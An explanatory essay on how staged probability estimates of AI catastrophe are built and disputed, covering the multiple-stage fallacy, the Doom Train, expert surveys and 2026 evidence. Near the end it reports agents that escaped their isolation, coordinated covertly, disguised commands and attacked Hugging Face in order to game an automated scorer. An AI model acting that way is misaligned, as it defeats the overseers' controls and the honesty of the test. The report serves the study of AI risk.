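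He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate in stages how many people will become customers, and get better estimates than they would by guessing the total. But a business can count how many people it loses at each stage. Nobody has that kind of record for superintelligence, so the example supports the method more than it supports anyone's numbers about AI.

### The opposite mistakes

Someone who is 80% sure of each of five steps may feel fairly sure of the conclusion, but if the steps are independent, its probability is only 33%. People allegedly make this mistake often, and in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) thought Yudkowsky's analysis might help explain it. Perhaps people learn not to multiply in full because, in ordinary life, someone who gets through several stages usually has some advantage that will help with the next.

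Pessimists can inflate a total probability by adding up many small overestimates. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD considers an event that could happen in several mutually exclusive ways, so that its probability is the sum of theirs. Ten routes to disaster at 8% each give a total of 80%. If the right figure for each was 3%, the total should have been 30%, but 8% and 3% both sound modest. TFD says people rarely do this sum openly and are more likely to call the case for something disjunctive, leaving the listener to imagine a large number. As with a long chain of steps, the remedy is to ask for the individual probabilities and how they are related.

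### Five steps to 2.6%

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and he used five stages anyway. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes them in a long reply. Each is a way for people to survive, with the blogger's probability that it works:

1. People never build superintelligent agents: 10%.
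2. They do, but ordinary training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment: 70%.
3. It isn't enough, but researchers solve alignment with better methods: 70%.
4. They don't, but an AI does something alarming before it reaches full strength, and people shut it down: 60%.
5. They don't shut it down, but AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

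0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

The 2.6% is his probability that misaligned AI will kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. He thinks people are much more likely to die this way than in a car accident, and he wants the world to do far more about the risk.

He answers the charge of fallacy by saying that each percentage already assumes the earlier hopes have failed. He also distinguishes his case from Silver's. A candidate who has won three stages will probably win the rest, but if ordinary training fails to align an AI, researchers might still be able to align it with more effort.

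Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound, but argues that someone can say "given that the earlier steps failed" without really imagining that they did. The problem is clearest in the second and third steps. The blogger expects researchers to solve alignment partly because they can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour developers want, but by the third step that has already failed. Harms suggests combining the two steps into one, with a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The arithmetic is the same, but 91% sounds much bolder than 70% twice, so a reader is more likely to ask what justifies it.

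How much this matters depends on how far the later figures should fall. Someone who was 70% sure that ordinary training would work, and then saw it fail, would have learned that alignment is harder than they thought and that their own judgement about it is unreliable. If they lowered both the third and fourth steps to 40%, the total would be

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.078.

That is three times the original estimate, but still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The second step matters as much as those two together, since reducing the chance of stopping there from 70% to 10% would triple the total again, to 23%.

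Harms's argument about that step has little to do with multiplication. He thinks training on human approval rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, so slaveholders who used such training would get an AI that argued for slavery. He calls this the disagreement he has least hope of resolving. The charge of fallacy can't resolve it either, because someone could combine probabilities correctly and still think ordinary training will probably work.

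### Where the reply succeeds and where it overreaches

The blogger had also written that taking the "outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms replies with his own chain, in which people survive the next hundred years of superintelligence only if they survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and in every year after that. Someone who knows nothing about 2093, and gives it and every other year a safe-sounding 99% chance of survival, ends up with a 63% chance that everyone dies. A default figure therefore isn't neutral when someone uses it many times. The same caution applies to pessimists, since Cappelen and colleagues rely on small risks accumulating over thousands of years when they doubt that oversight can last.

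Harms then divides the shutdown step into five requirements: the AI must be frightening, and people must notice, act together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, and concludes that 60% is much too confident. This shows well how easily the method can be turned around, but the estimate has the fault he is criticizing, because the requirements aren't independent. An AI frightening enough to unite governments would also be hard to miss. Even if we accept one in three, the total rises only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

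Harms is right that the five steps leave out some routes to catastrophe. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if almost every other AI were aligned. People might gradually lose power to systems that outcompete them, without any alignment failure that looks like a crisis. Harms also mentions misuse, which the 2.6% estimate doesn't cover. The blogger had estimated that risk separately at about 8%, so his P(doom) from AI of every kind is roughly 10%.

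Harms also objects that the blogger counts a ban as evidence against the book, even though the book's claim is conditional and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. Harms would therefore use only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of an early disaster, and if they do, it might be fine. This is a fairer test of the book. But without the first step and the shutdown step, the blogger's calculation still gives only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, so he still disagrees with the book's main claim. Two stages also leave less room for middling guesses, but they don't show why someone thinks it might be fine.

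### Eleven stops or 11,000

Shapira has never claimed that his own list is fit for this kind of arithmetic. He warned Robins that the stops weren't independent, and called multiplying them "fraught with peril", though useful as a rough approximation. He guessed that an AI would need 11,000 stops, but a longer list makes the problem worse if the connections between stops are missing. If each of 11,000 independent stops had one chance in a thousand of being true, the chance that all were false would be about 0.002%. His imagined version would be accurate because of the dense graph joining its stops. Robins described what that graph would have to contain, which is what comes next given that particular things have happened in a particular order.

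Nobody can answer thousands of questions like that in an interview. The rough total is still useful if the host treats it as a summary of what the guest has said and compares it with the guest's own overall estimate. When the two differ widely, as they did for Robins, either the answers don't mean what they seem to or the guest has reasons the questions didn't cover.

### Sceptics who won't choose

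In an online discussion of the book, one sceptic declined to choose a single stop. They didn't see why any of the steps to catastrophe was especially likely, and thought that reasonable precautions at each could make the final outcome extremely unlikely. They called this defence in depth, by which they mostly meant design choices that make an AI less inclined to harm people, such as training it on human writing and having other models check its work, more than measures to contain an AI that wanted to escape.

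This is a complete position, and asking for a single stop would misrepresent it. It does depend on the claim that the layers of protection would not all fail for the same reason, which the Doom Train does not cover. Four layers that each have a 20% chance of failing will all fail together only 0.16% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if whatever defeats one defeats them all. The sceptic's opponent in the discussion argued that a clever AI that never stops looking for a way round its safeguards will eventually find one, and that nobody knows how design choices affect an AI's inner motives. The sceptic replied that developers can already make AIs mostly do what they want, and that "know how" is an impossible standard if it means an exact proof. Neither said much about whether the layers would fail for the same reason. A host who met this objection could ask about that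 directly.

Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, distrusts the steps for a different reason. He thinks their concepts may not be sound enough to support a long argument. He compares the case for AI catastrophe to the case for a land value tax. Since nobody can make more land, taxing its value seems not to discourage anything useful, and many people have found this persuasive. But somebody has to measure the land's value separately from the value of what its owner has built there, and doing so can introduce inefficiency. Similarly, Sempere thinks some fears about AI came from imagining designs quite unlike today's systems, and he isn't sure which of those fears still apply.

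Sempere suggests estimating separately whether the concepts are good enough, which adds one more split at the top of a tree like Herrington and colleagues'. For example, a person might follow an argument to an 80% chance of extinction, give its concepts a 50% chance of being sound, and put extinction at 5% if they aren't. Their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%. They could accept every step and still have a much lower P(doom) than the steps imply. Pessimists can fairly question the 5%, since an argument with flawed concepts might overlook some dangers. Sempere's own estimate of the risk was about 10%, and he thought it was important but far from certain.

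He also worries about sceptics facing the argument one at a time. He paraphrases some enthusiasts as saying that every newcomer has their own peculiar objection, so they can persuade each person individually. A small, clever community has spent years preparing those answers, while people who find the whole idea absurd do other things. The community can then win every individual exchange even if the evidence as a whole favours the sceptics. He compares this to religious apologists who have a rebuttal ready for every common objection. This is a reason not to count each victory over a single stop as fresh evidence, though he accepts that it doesn't show the rebuttals are wrong.

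Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object at an earlier point. They say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, yet there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that the whole AI safety community accepts. They choose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to such a text, and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares do not lay out their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. They argue that suspecting a friendly AI of pretending is like suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office, and that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

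They have a point that the argument has no agreed text. Grace and others have written out numbered premises, but a sceptic who refutes one version will hear that the real argument is a different one. Their complaint about evidence is more debatable. One reader replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about them must rest partly on logic.

In practice, Barnett and colleagues still pick stops. They argue that developers can shape an AI's motives much more directly than evolution shaped people's, and that AI will pass through a long intermediate period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They place Microsoft in that middle range, since nobody could easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. On the Doom Train, the first argument would be claim 8, that superalignment is tractable, and the second would be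 claim 6, that capabilities will rise at a manageable pace.

### Doubts that fit no stop

Robins chose his stops willingly, but in 2025 most of his optimism came from the three outside reasons he gave Shapira. He had turned each into a factor, and he multiplied the total from his answers by all three:

- 0.75 for past false alarms
- 0.2 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions
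- 0.6 for AI developers and senior officials, who he thought would stop if they expected to die

The factors multiply to 0.09. They reduced Robins's original estimate from 30.63% to 2.76%, and his estimate after he revised one of his answers from 37.5% to 3.38%. A reader called Jason noticed that they also meant the result could not exceed 9%, whatever Robins thought about the stops.

Part of the problem was that Robins called the numbers Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 0.375 corresponds to odds of 0.6 (0.375 / 0.625). Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1% rather than 3.4%. Multiplying the odds also removes the 9% ceiling, so sufficiently strong evidence about AI could still outweigh other people's opinions.

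The factors also bring back the problem of independence. Forecasters may have low estimates partly because earlier predictions of doom failed, or because insiders seemed calm, in which case Robins counted the same evidence more than once. Shapira said Robins was smuggling in assumptions, and that anyone could add further factors to push the number back up, such as one for the mass extinctions in Earth's history. Shapira wanted "just one doom train", in which every consideration is a stop and the stops are as independent as possible. Robins preferred to keep other people's opinions separate. If his own reasoning somehow made him 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous, he said, the expert consensus should still bring him below 10%.

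Robins has the better case for keeping them apart, because "forecasters disagree with me" isn't an event on the way to catastrophe. But Shapira's objections to the individual factors were strong. He pointed out that surviving past false alarms tells us little, because people who were going to die out in 2027 would have survived them too. Robins agreed that this factor wasn't a proper Bayes factor and weakened it to 0.8. He changed the factor for forecasters to 0.4 after Shapira cited a 32% estimate of AI catastrophe from Samotsvety, and the one for insiders to 0.7 after hearing that former security officials had praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

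Shapira also argued that sceptics have no real consensus, since his guests reject doom for different reasons. Robins said he would trust the forecasters less if they disagreed in the same way. But disagreement about reasons weakens a shared conclusion only if the people who disagree are equally credible on every stop. If three sceptics each give a different stop a 90% chance and the other two stops 10%, and the stops are independent, each sceptic's P(doom) is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8%. Averaging their opinions stop by stop gives each stop 37% and raises P(doom) to 25%. If each sceptic is instead an expert on their favourite stop, and we trust them only about that one, P(doom) falls to 0.1%.

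For the forecasters' figure, Robins had relied on a 2023 study in which a group with an average P(doom) of 0.12% kept its view after months of discussion with people worried about AI. Another reader of his post pointed out that the organizers had deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI, so their average is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general think.

By August 2026, Robins had decided that reducing his estimate more than tenfold was a mistake. He dropped the factor for false alarms because most earlier prophets of doom had no expertise in what they feared. He thought the right comparison was with leading experts who warn that their own field could cause extinction, and the only other example he could find was nuclear weapons. He also accepted Shapira's point about survival.

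He dropped the factor for insiders because he had come to think it was politically naive. Developers might continue because they think the benefits justify the risk, or because no company can safely stop alone, and officials might say nothing because they haven't noticed or fear for their careers. Many insiders also no longer sounded calm. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to intervene and control the technology's pace.

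Only the forecasters remained. In a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance to AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Robins still trusted their record more than his own, but they had also given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He gave them a weight of 60% and his own 42.22% the remaining 40%:

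0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42.

His P(doom), meaning extinction or a comparably bad outcome, therefore rose from 3.38% to 17.42%. Little of the increase came from changes in his answers about the stops. If he had kept his 2025 answers and changed only how he allowed for other people's views, he would have reached 15.5%.

Robins calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically instead. The averaging method makes a bigger difference than anything he changed his mind about on the train. Applying the same weights to the logarithms of the odds, a common way of combining forecasts, turns his 42.22% and the forecasters' 0.88% into a P(doom) of 4.9%.

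## Whether the catalogues contain the reasons people actually have

Robins's answers to the 11 claims in 2025 implied a far higher chance of catastrophe than his initial estimate. Comparing two such figures is one way to test whether a list is complete. If they are far apart, the list is probably missing some of the person's reasons.

It is easier for a catalogue to cover every logical possibility than to include the reasons people actually have. Herrington and colleagues' tree covers every possible future, but a person who relies on an off switch can't find that reason on it. A better test than logical coverage is to collect objections from people who have never seen the list until new people stop adding new ones. Another is to take two people who disagree and ask how much closer their views would be if they knew which of the listed claims were true. Researchers have tried something like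 each of these.

### How the compiler's view affects the list

People who accept the argument for catastrophe have the strongest reason to collect objections to it, and they have usually heard the most. Shapira, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and the volunteers at PauseAI all accept some version of the argument, which affects how the entries read.

For example, the third claim on the Doom Train is "AI won't be a physical threat". Someone who thinks AI could black out a city but couldn't kill every human being has to reject the claim as worded, so they stay on the train despite having a good reason to expect humanity to survive. "We have a safe AI development process" doesn't fit the view of someone who thinks today's process is poor but will improve. An engineer who sees AI as ordinary software would be unlikely to express that view as "AI won't try to conquer the universe".

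Compilers also decide which objections belong together. The clearest case is Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who file objections under kinds of illusion. Shapira does something milder when he puts every complaint about method under "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", including distrust of long arguments, the record of false alarms and respect for forecasters. A sceptic might give each of these its own entry and combine some of the claims about how an ASI would behave.

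A catalogue also depends on who its compiler talks to. Shapira hears from guests willing to debate doom for an hour or more, and Mowshowitz chose questions partly because he had met strong disagreement about them. People who find the subject too silly to discuss are unlikely to influence either list.

### A sceptic's list and a bibliography

*Against Doom & Pause AI*, a catalogue by the blogger SE Gyges, collects essays by several writers against the view that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that the only rational response is a ban. Gyges thinks AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so.

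Gyges tries to include only claims that overlap little or not at all and that would, if disproved, considerably strengthen the case for inevitable doom. This rule is useful because pessimists can see what they would have to refute, and a long list is kept from looking stronger than it is. Shapira has no such rule, and Robins found two of Shapira's claims so similar that he gave them a single answer.

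Gyges doesn't fully keep to the rule, and admits that two entries, both Gyges's own essays, are a little redundant. Some other entries are about policy, such as an argument that a pause would be bad politics even if the risk is high. If that argument is wrong, a pause becomes more attractive, but the risk from AI is no higher.

Most of the technical entries support the same stop on the Doom Train, the claim that superalignment is tractable. Beren Millidge, whose blog supplies many of them, thinks aligning agents like today's language models is fairly straightforward and that ordinary research has a good chance of achieving it within ten years. Millidge also argues that models learn human values with almost no extra effort because people write about them so much. Another essay argues that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next. Gyges includes nothing suggesting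 that AGI is far off, that intelligence makes a mind good, or that an unaligned ASI would spare people.

Some of the other entries have no clear place among the 11 claims. Two of them are objections to "counting arguments". According to these arguments, training seems more likely to produce an AI that only pretends to be aligned than one that is genuinely aligned, because a pretender could have any of a huge variety of goals, whereas a genuinely aligned AI must have goals from a small acceptable set. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Both arguments assume a random draw from all the possibilities, but neither evolution nor training works that way. The objection also bears on Bensinger's comparison of AI systems to randomly chosen plans. Someone who accepts the objection has one less reason to expect bad goals, but still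 needs a reason to expect good ones.

Gyges also quotes a recent essay by Nick Bostrom, who formulated the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, because everyone alive today is on course to die within decades and superintelligence might change that. This reply isn't a stopping point, because someone could expect a substantial risk of catastrophe and still think people should take that risk. Even a perfect list of stopping points would not show why that person opposes a ban.

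Gyges adds an argument about "FOOM", slang for an AI improving itself so fast that society can't respond. Yudkowsky once asked whether a "brain in a box in a basement" could do this. Gyges answers that modern AI needs far too much electricity and computing power for that. Frontier research takes place at perhaps five companies, so people have about five places to worry about instead of thousands. Igor had raised electricity with Shapira as a limit on how far AI could advance, but Gyges uses it mainly to narrow where the danger could start. Gyges considers this the shakiest argument on the list, since algorithms or computers might become much more efficient.

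A sceptic can also choose to argue against a view that is easier to dispute. Gyges argues against near-certain doom, the most extreme opposing view. A reader could agree that doom isn't inevitable and still share Shapira's estimate of even odds by 2040.

A bibliography avoids the problem of wording by sending readers to what the sceptics wrote. Grace (2022), in *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI*, lists only five sources and marks the page as incomplete. Two feature the researcher Ben Garfinkel and are titled "How Sure Are We about This AI Stuff?", and a third is a debate between Yudkowsky and one other person. The others are Maciej Cegłowski's "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" and "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article by Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador. Garfinkel's and Cegłowski's pieces would have to share the Doom Train's stop about bad epistemology,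 although Garfinkel's title is about how strong the case is and Cegłowski's is about why the idea attracts people.

### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) takes its objections from interviews with AI experts. Vael Gates conducted the interviews, presenting the experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and recording their responses. Field used a language model to extract the objections from 42 of these interviews, and turned the nine most common into statements that people could agree or disagree with.

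Field then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

| Statement | Agreed | Nearest Doom Train claim |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | AGI isn't coming soon |
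| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | The opposite view supports "AGI isn't coming soon" |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | AI won't try to conquer the universe |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | The opposite view supports "AI won't try to conquer the universe" |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | AI won't be a physical threat |
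| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | None |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | None |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | None |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | None |

All five statements about what AI will be like have a rough counterpart on the train, so the survey doesn't reveal a popular technical objection that Shapira missed. This isn't a strict test, though, because Field kept only the most common objections, and a list is most likely to omit the rarer ones.

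The percentages also show that people can agree with an objection without rejecting the argument. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have said both that the risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (43 + 77 − 100). These people may think the risk is real but smaller than others claim.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop drives of its own. A person in the first cluster could get off the Doom Train at several stops because of one view of what AI is. Convincing that person that people could not switch AI off might leave this view unchanged.

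Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. And 51% expected AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many people accepted part of the idea without being familiar with the term.

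The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, and people already worried about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had each participant read one of four short passages, including a news article that didn't mention AGI. None of the passages clearly changed people's opinions, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism.

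### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Robins relied on this study for his forecasters' figure.

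The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of that fall came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4.

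Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't easily explain why the sceptics held their position after 80 hours, especially since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

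The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

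The other 95% of the disagreement need not come from reasons nobody has listed. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to any discovery that would raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.006 × 0.20 is already 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise notes that if a single question could be expected to settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The cruxes were also about the next few years, while the forecast ran to 2100.

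On longer-term questions, the groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Doom Train touches on all four subjects but doesn't always include the view the sceptics actually hold. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

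These sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. None of the 11 claims describes that delay, and it isn't what "AGI isn't coming soon" ordinarily means. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They still gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

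The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' top questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Investigating one group's questions might therefore do little to persuade the other. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. A list of claims about AI would not naturally include the views of trusted peers.

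Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of large animals. One commenter on the summary suggested that pessimists rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that this might be true, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

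The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common any of these reasons are. The 2026 survey of superforecasters that Robins used also can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because its questions were about a smaller catastrophe and an earlier date.

### How events in 2026 changed some of the stops

Even a complete list will go out of date. Sometimes new evidence refutes a stop. More often, someone who holds it keeps the conclusion but supports it with a different claim, which the evidence leaves open. Restating a stop this way is fine as long as the new version is specific enough that later evidence could refute it too.

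In December 2025, Devin Elliot told Shapira that language models were reaching their limits. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. The length of task that models can complete half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

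The estimates of how long these tasks take people are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error could put the time horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. The trend still refutes the claim that progress was about to stop in 2025, but "AGI isn't coming soon" could still be true for some meanings of "soon".

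One restated version is that AI does much better on tests than in real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. The November report also covered work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

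Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that AI can do, with 80% reliability, research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are more than 30 times longer. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid improvement on real work too. Between March and October, agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The gap between tests and real work is a reason to expect safety only for as long as it lasts, and the companies' next figures could weaken that reason.

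The idea that AI can't act in the world has changed more. Some how-skeptics thought that an AI without a body might only be able to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organized an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, just by communicating with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity test, had set up a message board inside a system for installing software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

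Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents successfully disguised commands as different ones. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall findings.

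The attack refutes the claim that software without a body can't act without authorization outside the system it runs on. It also weakens Gyges's reassurance that there are only five places to watch, because the attack started in one of them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot.

But breaking into a company's computers is very different from killing everyone. A sceptic can still hold, as some did in 2023, that extinction would require strong physical abilities or would be difficult even for advanced AI. The attack is close to the kind of demonstration those sceptics said would change their minds, although agents pursuing a better test score aren't clearly seeking power.

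"AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace" is harder to test, because "manageable" has no agreed meaning. In another November report, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself within a year. Naam cites two economists who find that extra spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. If they are right, a sceptic could restate this stopping point as a prediction that progress will slow when spending does.

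Pessimists restate their claims too. As Gyges argues, an AI in a basement can't improve itself explosively with anything like current technology, but the acceleration METR reported is inside a large company with enormous computing power. Pessimists can still fear rapid self-improvement in a data centre, where a shortage of electricity is less of an obstacle and people know where to look for it.
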